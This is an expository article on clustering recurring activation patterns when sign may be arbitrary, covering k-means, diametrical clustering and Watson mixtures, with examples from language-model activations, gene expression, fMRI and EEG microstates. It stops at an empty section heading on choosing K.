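# Clustering neural network activations into recurring states when the sign of a pattern may be arbitrary

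## What is clustered, and when the sign of a pattern is arbitrary

Clustering methods sort unlabelled data into groups of similar items. Researchers apply them to an artificial neural network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, to find out whether these activations keep returning to a small set of patterns. If they do, researchers can describe a long computation as a sequence of a few recurring states.

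The basic item in this work is the activation map, the list of numbers present at one place in a network at one moment. Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model from Meta, processes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and represents every token as a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model's layers then add their outputs to that vector one after another, and the running vector is called the residual stream. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes how individual units progressively update it until a final matrix turns it into scores for the next token. Copying out the 4,096 numbers after layer 8, while the model is processing the word "National", gives one activation map. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) fitted each of their models of Llama's activation space to 100 million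 such maps, all from one layer.

Calling a pattern a state implies more than that two maps look alike. The claim is clearest in research on the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records voltages at electrodes on the scalp. There, an activation map is the set of voltages at one instant, and "microstates" are scalp patterns that each last roughly a tenth of a second before another replaces them. *MICROSTATELAB*, which presents a software toolbox for finding microstates, lists the usual assumptions that the set of states is small, that much the same set appears generally, and that each state appears as a period in which the voltage layout is nearly stable. For a language model, the corresponding claim is that maps from many different texts lie close to one template, the vector that represents a cluster, and that a modest number of templates covers most of the data. Whether a state is stable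 over time is a separate question, since the model computes a new map for every token. A clustering algorithm cannot establish any of this by itself, because it returns as many groups as the analyst requests, even when the data contain no distinct clusters.

### k-means, with and without length

The most common algorithm is k-means. The analyst fixes K, the number of clusters, and picks K starting templates. The algorithm then assigns each item to the nearest template, replaces each template with the average of its items, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. For example, the items might be the points 1, 2, 9 and 10 on a line, with K = 2 and starting templates at 1 and 2. The first assignment gives the groups {1} and {2, 9, 10}, whose averages are 1 and 7. The point 2 is now closer to 1 than to 7, so it joins the first group. The averages become 1.5 and 9.5, and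 the assignments no longer change.

K-means is meant to minimize the sum of squared differences between the items and their templates, as *Efficient Sparse Spherical k-Means for Document Clustering* (2021) explains. Neither step can increase that sum, so the procedure settles, but it may settle on a poor arrangement because each step improves only on the previous one. The usual remedy is to restart. *clusterNOR* (2019) describes running the algorithm r times and keeping the run with the smallest squared distances, which takes r times as much computation. It also describes a way to spread out the starting templates by picking each new one at random from the data, with a probability that grows with the squared distance to the templates already chosen. The starting templates matter most when the clusters are faint. *A Geometric Analysis of Initialization Bias in Spherical K-means* (2026) studies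 that case, in which the final templates can depend on the initial ones as well as on the data.

Ordinary k-means is sensitive to vector length. For example, (3, 4) and (30, 40) are far apart even though they point the same way. Analysts are often interested in direction, and cosine similarity compares only that. To compute it, we scale both vectors to length one and take their inner product, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for exact opposites. Sra (2016), in *Directional Statistics in Machine Learning*, gives text as the standard motivation, since a long document and a short one on the same subject differ mainly in length. He also shows that cosine similarity equals the Pearson correlation if we first subtract from each vector the mean of its entries.

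Spherical k-means, the version for unit-length vectors, changes both steps slightly:

- Assign each vector x to the template c with the largest inner product ⟨x, c⟩.
- Add up the vectors in each cluster and scale the sum to length one. As *Accelerating Spherical k-Means* (2021) notes, the algorithm never needs the arithmetic mean, because the rescaling would cancel the division.

For vectors of length one, the squared distance between x and c equals 2 − 2⟨x, c⟩, so the nearest template is also the most similar one. The two algorithms differ in that one discards length at the start and keeps the templates at length one. This can cause problems in language models, where a few very large coordinates can dominate the cosine unless the analyst centres or rescales the data.

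Both algorithms are sensitive to sign. A unit vector x and its negative −x have a cosine similarity of −1 and lie at distance 2, as far apart as two unit vectors can be. If a cluster contained equal numbers of x and −x, its sum would be zero, and a zero vector has no direction to serve as a template. Sra therefore distinguishes directions from axes. An axis is a line through the origin, so x and −x are opposite directions but the same axis. Clustering that ignores sign treats the data as axes, usually by squaring the inner product, so that −0.9 counts as much as 0.9. Whether an activation map is better treated as a direction or as an axis depends on where its sign comes from.

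### Where an arbitrary sign comes from

Some signs are arbitrary for purely mathematical reasons. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of data varies most, then the direction of most remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first principal component is the unit vector v that maximizes vᵀΣv, where Σ is the matrix of covariances between the variables. Replacing v with −v leaves this value unchanged because the two minus signs cancel. Equivalently, v is an eigenvector of Σ, so Σv = λv for some number λ, and therefore Σ(−v) = λ(−v). *Principal Component Analysis* (2018) illustrates the point with a well-known set of flower measurements. Each of the two axes can point either way, so the same data have four equally correct scatter plots.

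Software has to print one sign, and packages choose it by different rules. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) compares three of them. Stata makes the sum of a component's entries positive, Matlab makes the entry with the largest absolute value positive, and R's princomp function makes the first entry nonnegative. Stata and R would leave a component proportional to (2, 2, −3) unchanged, while Matlab would turn it into (−2, −2, 3). R would reverse it too if the third variable were listed first, even though the data are the same. When Lau reanalysed an index of social distancing from a cash-transfer experiment in Ghana, the estimated effect of the transfers was positive or negative depending on which survey question came first in the list. Even with a fixed convention, a small change in the sample can reverse the whole component when the quantity that decides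 the sign is close to zero.

The algebra does not determine the sign of the axis. Each data point has a score, which is its position along that axis. Reversing the axis reverses the sign of every score, so the product of score and axis is unchanged. *One out of ten independent components shows flipped polarity* makes the same point about independent component analysis, a related method common in EEG research, because 1 × 1 gives the same result as −1 × −1. Two tokens at opposite ends of a component are still at opposite ends after the flip. Shafran and colleagues describe each cluster by a centre and by axes of variation around it. Because the sign of an axis is arbitrary, they labelled the texts at its two extremes separately, and they found both ends interpretable. By contrast, they treat the centre as an absolute location in activation space, so its negative is a different location.

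A sign can also alternate for physical reasons. Much of the EEG consists of oscillations, and an oscillating source reverses its electric field every half-cycle. Positive electrodes become negative and vice versa, while the spatial layout stays the same. *Electroencephalographic Biomarkers in Tinnitus*, a review of EEG research, describes this stable layout and periodically inverting polarity across successive peaks of field strength. Ordinary k-means would generally put the two halves of the cycle in different clusters, and *Modeling Uncertainties in EEG Microstates* gives this as a large part of the reason EEG researchers modified the algorithm. Once they merge the halves, a state should recur twice per cycle. *Frequency Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Wakefulness and NREM Sleep* reports this pattern for oscillations at 10 cycles per second, which go with microstates that recur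 at twice that rate.

Here the instrument does measure the sign, but the researcher chooses to ignore it. This makes sense for a resting brain, because the phase of the oscillation at the moment of sampling has no special importance. There is less reason to ignore the sign when an experiment fixes the timing. The P300, for example, is named for the positive voltage that appears about 300 milliseconds after a rare or important stimulus. Tsubaki, Kashihara and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity-considered EEG microstates improve classification accuracy of oddball stimulus*, therefore kept polarity in recordings aligned to a stimulus, which turned five templates into ten labels. Anatomy is another reason to take polarity seriously, because according to *One out of ten independent components shows flipped polarity*, it depends on whether input reaches the cortical cells near the cell body or at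 the far end of their branches.

The design of an artificial network is the remaining source of arbitrary signs. Consider a unit that multiplies its inputs by weights w, adds a constant b, applies the function tanh and passes the result on with an outgoing weight a. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z),

a · tanh(w·x + b) = (−a) · tanh(−w·x − b).

For some activation functions, flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together flips the sign of its activation but leaves its contribution to the rest of the network unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) calls this the sign-flip symmetry. A layer with h such units has 2ʰ equivalent versions, and training arrives at one of them by chance. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the symmetry for tanh, but for ReLU,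 which outputs z when z is positive and zero otherwise, they list only rescaling by positive numbers. Many recent language models use gated units, which multiply two quantities computed from the input. Gerstner and Schütze point out that one of the two, the linear input, can change sign together with the output weights without changing what the unit does.

In some models, the signs of the residual stream's coordinates are also arbitrary. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shows that this depends on how a model normalises its vectors. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, divides a vector by the root of its mean square, and squaring removes signs. Any single coordinate can therefore be flipped without changing the model's output, provided all the weights that write to it or read from it are adjusted to match. LayerNorm subtracts the mean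 of the entries before dividing, and flipping one coordinate would change that mean, so the coordinates can only be flipped all at once. With 4,096 coordinates, an RMSNorm model has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ equivalent sign settings. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its argument is short algebra, and Sweeney checked it numerically. Random flips and reorderings in five RMSNorm models changed the output scores by less than 0.00013, while independent flips in GPT-2, a LayerNorm model, changed them by more than 100.

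These sign flips are not a reason to use sign-blind clustering on language-model activations, because a change of coordinate signs applies to every activation map of the network at once. If two maps x and y both have coordinate 17 reversed, the product of their 17th entries is unchanged, and so are their inner product and their distance. k-means on a single network therefore finds the same clusters whichever version training produced. The flips matter when someone compares coordinates or templates between two networks.

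### Where the sign is information

In one trained network with fixed weights, a raw activation map and its negative are different inputs to the next layer. Gerstner and Schütze give the example of a residual stream whose current prediction for the next token is "review". One unit may add more of the "review" vector, which strengthens the prediction, while another may subtract it, which weakens the prediction. A gated unit can do either, depending on the context. The sign of the activation in each case is a convention of the weights, as above, but strengthening and weakening a prediction are different effects. Clustering these contributions without regard to sign would put them in the same group.

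A ReLU unit outputs 2 for an input of 2 and 0 for an input of −2. Its output is never negative, so the negative of a map of ReLU outputs does not occur. The cosine similarity between two such maps is also never negative. If the templates are averages of maps, squaring the similarity therefore does not change which template is most similar, and sign-blind and ordinary assignment agree. They can differ once the analyst subtracts each unit's mean over samples, because a unit that is less active than usual then has a negative value. That value still means "below average", and there is no general reason to equate a pattern of units above their averages with the same units below theirs.

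Sign also affects K, the number of clusters. Tsubaki and colleagues' five templates and ten labels come from the same five layouts, so a count of states means little unless the reader knows whether opposite patterns share a cluster. Researchers can't choose K by goodness of fit alone, because adding a template never makes the best possible fit worse. Readers of any study that reports recurring states need to know how the researchers chose K and how they treated sign. They also need to know how the geometry of the data affected the result, because a large shared mean or a few outsized coordinates can make unrelated maps look alike, and k-means will still divide them into clusters.

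## Gene expression: clustering opposite patterns together

A DNA microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in a sample of cells by the amount of messenger RNA each has produced. A series of experiments gives each gene a vector with one entry per experiment. Genes whose activity rises and falls together often have related functions, so biologists cluster the vectors to guess what unfamiliar genes do. *Diametrical Clustering for identifying anti-correlated gene clusters* (Dhillon, Marcotte and Roshan, 2003) argued that genes with opposite vectors often have related functions too, and that standard clustering methods separate them.

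In one of their examples, from yeast, the enzyme made from the gene SER3 carries out the first committed step in producing the amino acid serine, while the enzyme made from CHA1 breaks serine down. The two genes' expression has a correlation of −0.7, so a method that groups genes by positive correlation would put them in different clusters even though both are involved in serine metabolism. Expression can also be anti-correlated when one gene represses another. To check that such cases are common, Dhillon and colleagues compared each pair's correlation with the overlap between their functional labels, for all the yeast genes in a database of known functions. The overlap was high for both strongly correlated and strongly anti-correlated pairs. This supports the approach on average, though it can't establish that any particular pair of anti-correlated genes is related.

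Unlike the sign of a principal component, the sign of a gene's vector is not arbitrary. Raw expression levels are never negative, so opposite vectors appear only after preprocessing. For one yeast data set, Dhillon and colleagues subtracted from each gene's vector the mean of its entries and scaled the result to length one, so the inner product of two vectors is their correlation. For human cells, they divided each expression level by the gene's level at time zero and took the logarithm, so a negative entry means that the gene is less active than it was at the start. They ignored the vectors' signs while forming clusters, then used them to divide each cluster into two groups with opposite patterns.

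### How diametrical clustering works

The method treats x and −x the same because it squares the inner product. Opposite vectors would cancel in a mean, so Dhillon and colleagues instead use the unit vector μ that maximizes the sum of its squared inner products with the cluster's members. Each term (μᵀx)² equals μᵀ(xxᵀ)μ, so the sum is μᵀAμ, where A is the sum of xxᵀ over the cluster.

The best μ is the leading eigenvector of A, the one with the largest eigenvalue. To see why, let v₁, v₂, … be the eigenvectors of A, at right angles to each other and of length one, with eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. Any unit vector μ is a combination α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … in which the squares of the coefficients add up to one. Then

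μᵀAμ = α₁²λ₁ + α₂²λ₂ + …

which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues. It is largest when all the weight falls on λ₁, that is, when μ = v₁ or μ = −v₁. The algorithm therefore alternates between two steps:

- Assign each vector x to the template with the largest (μᵀx)².
- Replace each template with the leading eigenvector of its cluster's matrix A.

Neither step can lower the total of the squared inner products, and that total can't exceed the sum of the data vectors' squared lengths, so the procedure converges, though like k-means it may settle on a poor arrangement. Dhillon and colleagues typically needed 15 to 20 rounds. *The Multivariate Watson Distribution* (Sra and Karp, 2011) describes a second step that needs less computation, which multiplies the old template μ by A once and scales the result to length one. Multiplying by A stretches the part of μ along the leading eigenvector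 v₁ more than the other parts, so the template turns toward v₁ without necessarily reaching it, and the total still can't fall.

At the end, the sign of μᵀx splits each cluster in two, so K templates yield up to 2K groups. Dhillon and colleagues point out that the algorithm does not force clusters to contain opposite patterns, since one of the two groups will be empty if a cluster has no opposite members. That is true of a tight cluster on one side of the origin, but randomly scattered directions would fill both groups about equally. Two well-filled groups are therefore not by themselves evidence of two opposed systems.

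### Four points

A small example with K = 2 shows how much the two algorithms can differ. The four points are a = (2, 1), b = −a = (−2, −1), c = (1, −2) and d = −c = (−1, 2). The line through a and b is perpendicular to the line through c and d, and all four points have squared length 5.

If ordinary k-means puts a and c together, their mean is (1.5, −0.5). Each lies at a squared distance of 0.5² + 1.5² = 2.5 from it, so the pair has an error of 5. The pair {b, d} also has an error of 5, for a total of 10. If k-means instead pairs a with b and c with d, both means are (0, 0) and each point contributes its full squared length. The total is then 20, the same as with a single cluster. Pairing a with d and b with c also gives 10. Leaving one point alone and grouping the other three gives about 13.3, so 10 is the lowest error possible with two clusters.

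Suppose the sign-blind algorithm starts with the templates (1, 0) and (0, 1). Points a and b each have a squared inner product of 4 with the first template and 1 with the second, while c and d have 1 and 4, so the first assignment gives {a, b} and {c, d}. The matrix A for {a, b} has rows (8, 4) and (4, 2), and multiplying it by (1, 0) gives (8, 4), which points along a. Similarly, the second template moves to the line through c and d. Each point now has a squared inner product of 5 with its own template and 0 with the other, so the sum is 20, which is the total squared length of the data.

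| Clusters | Squared error in k-means (lower is better) | Best sum of squared inner products (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b}, {c, d} | 20 | 20 |
| {a, c}, {b, d} | 10 | 10 |
| {a, d}, {b, c} | 10 | 10 |

The starting templates hardly matter here. Because a and c are at right angles, whichever of the two templates fits a better must fit c worse. The first assignment is therefore correct unless the templates fit equally well.

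### Why doubling K is an unreliable repair

An alternative is to run ordinary k-means with 2K clusters, one for each end of each axis, and then merge the opposite ones. Sra and Karp illustrate how this can fail, using points on a circle that form two clusters of axes. Ordinary k-means missed these clusters when run with two templates and with four, and its templates lay inside the circle, while diametrical clustering recovered both axes. This single drawing doesn't show how often the 2K-cluster method fails, but there are general reasons to expect problems with it.

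Ordinary k-means places templates wherever they reduce squared error most, so it may split one end of an axis in two instead of placing templates in opposite pairs. Consider the points (3, 1), (3, −1), (0, 3) and (0, −3). With K = 2, the sign-blind algorithm's best solution has a horizontal axis for the first two points and a vertical axis for the others. Ordinary k-means with K doubled to four gives every point its own cluster. Merging opposite clusters then leaves three, because the horizontal axis has points at only one end and k-means has split them.

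Merging can also fail when one end of an axis has very few members. K-means may not give them their own template and instead assign them to an unrelated cluster, which leaves nothing to merge. Even when both ends have templates, k-means estimates each from only part of the data, so the two will rarely be exact opposites. The analyst then needs to set a threshold for how close to opposite two templates must be to merge them.

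Crystallographers face a larger version of this problem. They often write a crystal's orientation as a vector of four numbers, where x and −x describe the same orientation. A cubic crystal also looks the same after any of 24 rotations, so each orientation has 48 equivalent vectors. *Statistical Estimation and Clustering of Group-invariant Orientation Parameters* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2015) notes that clustering by distance has to distinguish groups that exist only because of symmetry from groups that reflect different orientations. The paper instead builds the symmetry into its model, and reports that this model finds multiple orientations in a sample more accurately than k-means.

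### Opposed systems in yeast and human cells

In their largest analysis, Dhillon and colleagues clustered 5,246 yeast genes over 300 experiments, using 40 templates that each had two opposite groups, for 80 groups in total. The serine genes SER3 and CHA1 were in opposite halves of one cluster. In another, many genes for taking up iron and copper were opposite a group containing CCC1, which moves excess iron into storage. A third cluster had more than 50 ribosomal genes, which help to build proteins, in one half and mostly genes of unknown function in the other. The serine and iron results agree with known biology. The ribosomal result suggests a hypothesis about what the unknown genes might do.

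The human data covered 517 genes in skin cells called fibroblasts after researchers added serum, which prompts resting cells to grow. One group of 80 genes became less active soon afterwards and recovered later, while a group involved in inflammation and signalling between cells showed the opposite pattern. Of those 80 genes, 73 had no known function. Dhillon and colleagues concluded that biologists had neglected the genes that switch off in response to serum. Positive correlation alone could have found the same 80 genes, but pairing opposite patterns also shows which better-known process they run opposite to.

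The method performed roughly as well as its rivals on conventional measures. On the fibroblast data, it and a graph-based method called CLICK both scored 0.88 for how closely genes matched their own group's mean. CLICK's groups were better separated, with an average similarity between group means of −0.34, compared with −0.09 for the method. These measures don't directly reward finding opposite patterns, so they are a weak test of the method's purpose. Dhillon and colleagues chose K largely for practical reasons. They used five templates for the fibroblast data because splitting each template's genes into two opposite groups gave ten groups, which allowed a comparison with published results.

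### One signed atom per sample

Dhillon and colleagues note that their algorithm groups vectors by their closeness to lines, whereas k-means uses closeness to points. This leads to another description of the same method, as a way to compress data. A dictionary is a list of reference vectors, called atoms, from which we try to rebuild each sample. Suppose we may use only one atom μ for each sample, multiplied by a number s that can be positive or negative. The squared error for a unit-length atom is

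‖x − sμ‖² = ‖x‖² − 2s(μᵀx) + s².

The best s is μᵀx, which leaves an error of ‖x‖² − (μᵀx)². The best atom for x therefore has the largest (μᵀx)², as in the assignment step. For a fixed group of samples, the atom with the smallest total error maximizes the sum of (μᵀx)², so it is again the leading eigenvector. The two problems have the same solutions because the total squared length of the data is fixed.

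Fixing s at 1 and letting the atoms have any length would turn this into ordinary k-means. If s had to be zero or positive, a pattern and its negative would need separate atoms. Diametrical clustering allows either sign, so it ignores the sign when choosing an atom but keeps it in s. In the example above, the two atoms lie along a and c, the coefficients of a and b are √5 and −√5, and the atoms reconstruct all four points exactly. Larger dictionaries, including those that researchers fit to language models, combine several atoms per sample, so they no longer assign each sample to a single cluster.

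The description also gives a measure of fit, the explained variance, which is the sum of the squared inner products divided by the total squared length. It is 100% for the pairing {a, b} and {c, d}, and 50% for each of the other two pairings.

### A probability distribution for axes

Diametrical clustering treats every template the same way, even if one cluster is tight and another diffuse. Sra and Karp address this with the Watson distribution, whose density on unit vectors is proportional to exp(κ(μᵀx)²). Because μᵀx is squared, the density is the same at x and −x. When κ is positive, the probability gathers around both ends of the axis μ, more tightly as κ grows. When κ is zero, the distribution is uniform, and when κ is negative, the probability gathers in a band at right angles to μ.

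A mixture of K Watson distributions gives each cluster its own axis μⱼ, concentration κⱼ and share of the data πⱼ. Sra and Karp fit it by expectation-maximization, which again alternates between two steps. The expectation step computes the probability that each sample came from each cluster. The maximization step uses these probabilities as weights in the matrix A. The new axis is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue if κⱼ is positive, or the smallest if κⱼ is negative. The step then sets κⱼ from the weighted average of (μⱼᵀx)² in the cluster. For p-dimensional vectors in uniformly random directions, this average is 1/p, which corresponds to κ = 0. Other averages require solving an equation that is numerically difficult in high dimensions, and much of the paper derives accurate formulas for the solution.

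To recover diametrical clustering, give all clusters the same κ. The odds that x came from cluster 1 rather than cluster 2 are then

(π₁/π₂) · exp(κ[(μ₁ᵀx)² − (μ₂ᵀx)²]).

If a sample's squared inner products with two templates are 0.6 and 0.5 and the templates have equal shares, the odds favoring the first template are about 1.35 to 1 at κ = 3 and 148 to 1 at κ = 50. As κ grows without limit, the probability that each sample belongs to the template with the largest squared inner product approaches 1.

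Sra and Karp tested the value of a separate κ on simulated data with 30 dimensions and two clusters of 200 points. They kept one cluster at κ = 3, which is close to uniform in 30 dimensions, and varied the other. When the second cluster was also diffuse, both methods assigned little more than half the points correctly, which is near chance. When the second cluster had κ = 50, the mixture averaged 99.5% and diametrical clustering 66%. The points came from Watson distributions, which favours the mixture, but the result still shows that nearest-axis assignment handles a tight cluster inside a diffuse background badly.

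Sra and Karp's gene results are less persuasive. On three data sets from the original study, the mixture and diametrical clustering had almost the same average squared inner product between genes and templates. For the fibroblast data with K = 2, it was 0.70 in every run of both methods. Sra and Karp still credit the mixture with better separation between clusters. The separation score, for which lower is better, averaged −0.01 for the mixture and 0.26 for diametrical clustering on the same fibroblast data.

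With two clusters, the score depends only on the inner product of the two templates, and each template's sign is arbitrary. Both methods' scores ranged from −0.65 to 0.65, as would happen if every run found the same two axes but some runs reversed one of them. Seven runs at 0.65 and three at −0.65 would average exactly 0.26. The formula printed in the paper takes the smaller of the inner product and its negative, which can never be positive, so the reported scores must come from a different calculation. The printed formula would also be a poor measure, because it is lowest when the two axes coincide. The absolute value of the inner product would have avoided the problem. The reported separation scores are not evidence that the mixture found better clusters in the gene data.

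### Leading eigenvectors in brain imaging

In gene expression studies, researchers measure the sign and choose to ignore it. Sign-blind clustering has since been applied to vectors whose sign is undetermined, in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen across the brain. Leading eigenvector dynamics analysis (LEiDA) uses fMRI to look for recurring patterns of coordination between brain regions. It estimates the phase of each region's signal at every moment, meaning the signal's position in its cycle of rises and falls. It then builds a matrix of how closely each pair of regions agrees in phase, and keeps only that matrix's leading eigenvector. With 100 regions, this reduces 10,000 entries to 100.

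According to *Metastability as a candidate neuromechanistic biomarker of schizophrenia pathology*, the whole brain shares one dominant phase direction if all the entries of v have the same sign, while mixed signs divide the regions into two communities with opposite orientations. Reversing every sign leaves this division unchanged, so v and −v describe the same state.

Earlier studies fixed the sign by a convention, such as reversing any vector with more positive than negative entries, and then ran ordinary k-means. This works well when nearly all the regions have the same sign. When the positive and negative communities are almost equal in size, two nearly identical brain patterns can get opposite signs. Sign conventions for principal components have the same problem. Chen and colleagues warn of a related loss in crystallography, where folding every measurement into one standard zone destroys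 information needed to estimate the average orientation.

Olsen, Ortvald and colleagues (2023), in *Angular Central Gaussian and Watson Mixture Models*, note that researchers usually ignore the sign symmetry when modelling these eigenvectors. They fitted mixtures of Watson distributions and mixtures of angular central Gaussian distributions to fMRI data recorded during a motor task. The angular central Gaussian is more flexible because its clusters can be wider in some directions than in others, whereas a Watson cluster spreads equally in all directions around its axis. Olsen and colleagues also developed hidden Markov versions of both models, which add probabilities for moving from one state to the next.

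Other studies use diametrical clustering itself. *Psilocybin modulation of time-varying functional connectivity is associated with plasma psilocin*, by Olsen, Lykkebo-Valløe and colleagues, presents it as an improved way to define LEiDA states, and measures how often each state occurs and how long it lasts. *Effects of an Oral Contraceptive on Dynamic Brain States and Network Modularity*, which follows one person over many scans, applies it with every K from 2 to 20, so readers can see whether a finding depends on one choice of K. By contrast, *Brain dynamics of attentional, default-mode and limbic networks are disrupted at rest*, a study of post-COVID-19 syndrome, clusters leading eigenvectors with k-means. The researchers tried K from 5 to 10 and chose 5, using an index that favours compact, well-separated clusters. Since 5 was the smallest value tried, a smaller K might have scored better.

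A sign-blind method can't recover information missing from the eigenvector, such as which of two regions leads the other. If the matrix records only the cosine of their phase difference, the entry is the same whether the first region leads or lags by a given amount. Olsen, Brammer and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Dynamic Human Brain Phase Coherence Networks*, argue that a full analysis of phase coherence requires complex numbers, which can keep the direction of the lag. This widens the ambiguity, because we can multiply a complex eigenvector by any complex number of length one rather than only by −1. *Uncovering Brain Dynamics Using Directional Statistics and Functional Neuroimaging Data* extends sign-invariant models to electrical and magnetic recordings of the brain, where a version of k-means with the same squared similarity was already in use.

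## Brain electrical maps: from recordings to a small set of states

In 1995, Pascual-Marqui, Michel and Lehmann introduced a variant of k-means for EEG. Researchers call it modified k-means and use it to find microstates. They first select the activation maps to cluster, and after clustering they turn the resulting templates into a sequence of states. Choices at every step affect the result, including how long the states appear to last.

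### From voltages to templates

In *Information-Theoretical Analysis of EEG Microstate Sequences in Python*, von Wegner and Laufs (2018) demonstrate the procedure on a recording of one man resting with his eyes closed. Thirty electrodes each took 250 readings a second for 192 seconds, which gives 48,000 maps of 30 numbers. A filter first removes fluctuations below 1 or above 40 cycles per second. Because voltages depend on the choice of reference point, Ghosh, Sobrino and colleagues (2026) advise centring each map by subtracting its mean from every entry (*Tutorial on using EEG microstates to study moment-to-moment large-scale functional brain network*).

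The next step keeps only moments when the electric field is strong. Global field power (GFP) measures the field's strength as the standard deviation of a map's entries. For a centred map with n entries, GFP is the length of the map, taken as a vector, divided by √n. Researchers usually cluster only the maps at local peaks of GFP, where the signal stands out most from the noise. The example recording has 21.5 peaks per second, so about 4,100 of the 48,000 maps remain. In their tutorial on infant and toddler recordings, Ghosh and colleagues take 1,000 peaks from each recording. With only 500 peaks, the templates for the older children were unreliable.

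Selecting GFP peaks makes polarity a practical problem, because an oscillation at 10 cycles per second produces 20 peaks per second of alternating polarity. Lamoš, Bočková and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease*, give the usual reason for ignoring polarity, which is that the same groups of neurons generate both halves of the oscillation.

Faremi, Visentin and Longo (2026), in *Interpretable EEG Microstate Discovery via Variational Deep Embedding*, used a neural network that compresses scalp maps and clusters the compressed versions. They had to make the network treat a map and its negative as the same state. To do this, they trained it on sign-reversed copies of the maps, accepted either polarity in its reconstructions, and penalised it for encoding a map and its negative differently. They report that without these measures, each polarity gets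 its own clusters and the useful number of clusters halves.

Modified k-means is designed to ignore the sign of a map. It solves the single-atom problem from the gene expression section, so it assigns maps and updates templates the same way diametrical clustering does.

The difference is that Dhillon and colleagues scaled every gene's vector to length one, whereas modified k-means leaves the maps at their original strength. A map's contribution to the matrix A, whose leading eigenvector is the template, grows with the square of its length, so a map twice as strong counts four times as much. For example, a cluster of (2, 0) and (0, 1) gets the template (1, 0). If both vectors had length one, every direction would fit equally well. Weighting by strength makes sense if weak maps are mostly noise, but it also lets a few strong artefacts move a template. Ghosh and colleagues therefore discard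 peaks above a threshold.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend 50 restarts of the algorithm, because fewer restarts gave inconsistent solutions in their tests. The software by von Wegner and Laufs runs 10 by default.

To compare people, researchers need a common set of templates. Many first cluster each person's maps, then cluster the pooled templates from everyone. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Evidence-Aware Framework for EEG Microstate Analysis*, point out that this limits the influence of people with more GFP peaks. Wei, Ramautar and colleagues (2018), in *EEG Microstates Indicate Heightened Somatic Awareness in Insomnia*, also require the second round to put each person's templates in different group clusters as far as K allows, so that it doesn't merge two of that person's states unnecessarily.

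The clusters come out in random order, so researchers name them by comparing their maps with four standard ones, A to D. Map D is often circular, but von Wegner and Laufs sometimes got a version with a vertical axis. They say users can accept such a result or cluster again, since the outcome differs between runs. An analyst who reruns the algorithm until the familiar map appears will overstate how well the data agree with earlier studies.

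### How long a state lasts

Back-fitting labels each moment of the recording with the template that has the highest squared or absolute correlation with the map at that moment, so polarity again makes no difference. Some researchers label every reading this way. Others label only the GFP peaks and place the boundary between two states halfway between neighbouring peaks.

Many researchers then smooth the sequence of state labels. Ghosh and colleagues change the labels in every segment shorter than 30 milliseconds to the next most likely state, repeating this until no short segments remain. From the smoothed sequence, they compute each state's average duration, the number of times it occurs per second, and its coverage, the share of the recording it occupies. They also compute how often each state follows each of the others.

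These processing choices strongly affect how long states last. Von Wegner and Laufs describe a pipeline that labels every reading and has no smoothing step. In their example, the four states have probabilities between 0.767 and 0.799 of continuing from one reading to the next. A state with probability p of continuing lasts 1/(1 − p) readings on average, so these states last only 17 to 20 milliseconds on average. Ghosh and colleagues give the typical duration of a microstate as 60 to 120 milliseconds.

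Wei and colleagues labelled only the peaks, and the microstates' average durations ranged from 47 to 63 milliseconds. With 20 peaks a second, possible boundaries are about 50 milliseconds apart on average, so states much shorter than that can rarely appear. Wei and colleagues also labelled every reading, and the resulting measures were almost perfectly correlated with those from the peaks. The two methods would therefore rank people in nearly the same order, but the durations themselves could still differ. Comparisons between groups are safer than claims about how long a brain state lasts. In the same study, for example, microstate C was shorter on average in people with insomnia (53 milliseconds) than in people without it (61 milliseconds).

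Transitions between states also have a preferred direction. In the example recording, C gives way to D at 11.6% of readings, while D gives way to C at only 5.6%. Von Wegner and Laufs also tested whether the next state depends only on the present one, as in a Markov chain, and clearly rejected this. An artificial sequence they generated with the same transition probabilities and no further memory passed the test. The real sequence had additional regularities, including periodic ones linked to the brain's rhythm at 8 to 12 cycles per second.

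### What explained variance measures

EEG researchers call their measure of fit global explained variance (GEV). If ρ(t) is the correlation between the map at moment t and its assigned template, then

GEV = Σ GFP(t)² ρ(t)² / Σ GFP(t)².

Squaring ρ removes polarity, and the factor GFP² gives strong maps more weight. If one map has a GFP of 2 and a correlation of −0.9, and another has a GFP of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, GEV is (4 × 0.81 + 1 × 0.25)/5, or about 0.70. The plain average of the squared correlations is 0.53. For centred maps, GEV equals Σ(μᵀx)²/Σ‖x‖², which is the explained variance from the gene expression section without the scaling to length one. Modified k-means therefore maximises GEV directly for the maps it clusters.

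Wu and colleagues applied the procedure to four data sets with 1,352 people in total. GEV was 0.66 to 0.73 with four templates and 0.72 to 0.78 with seven. These figures cover only GFP peaks and only oscillations between 8 and 13 cycles per second.

GEV values are hard to compare across studies. Wei and colleagues and Lamoš and colleagues used the same kind of electrode net, kept 204 electrodes and settled on five templates. Yet Wei and colleagues report a GEV of about 66%, while Lamoš and colleagues report 82% to 85%. GEV can change with the filtering, which moments are included, and whether the templates come from one person or a group.

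A high GEV also doesn't show that the maps form clusters. Points spread evenly in every direction on a plane have no clusters, yet two templates at right angles explain 82% of their squared length, because every point is within 45 degrees of an axis. Four evenly spaced axes explain 95%. A recording has many more than two dimensions, but the skull and scalp blur the electric field, so nearby electrodes record similar voltages and a few broad layouts account for much of the variation. Some of the 0.66 to 0.73 GEV would therefore remain even if brain maps varied continuously.

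### Choosing K, and why one criterion fails for wide networks

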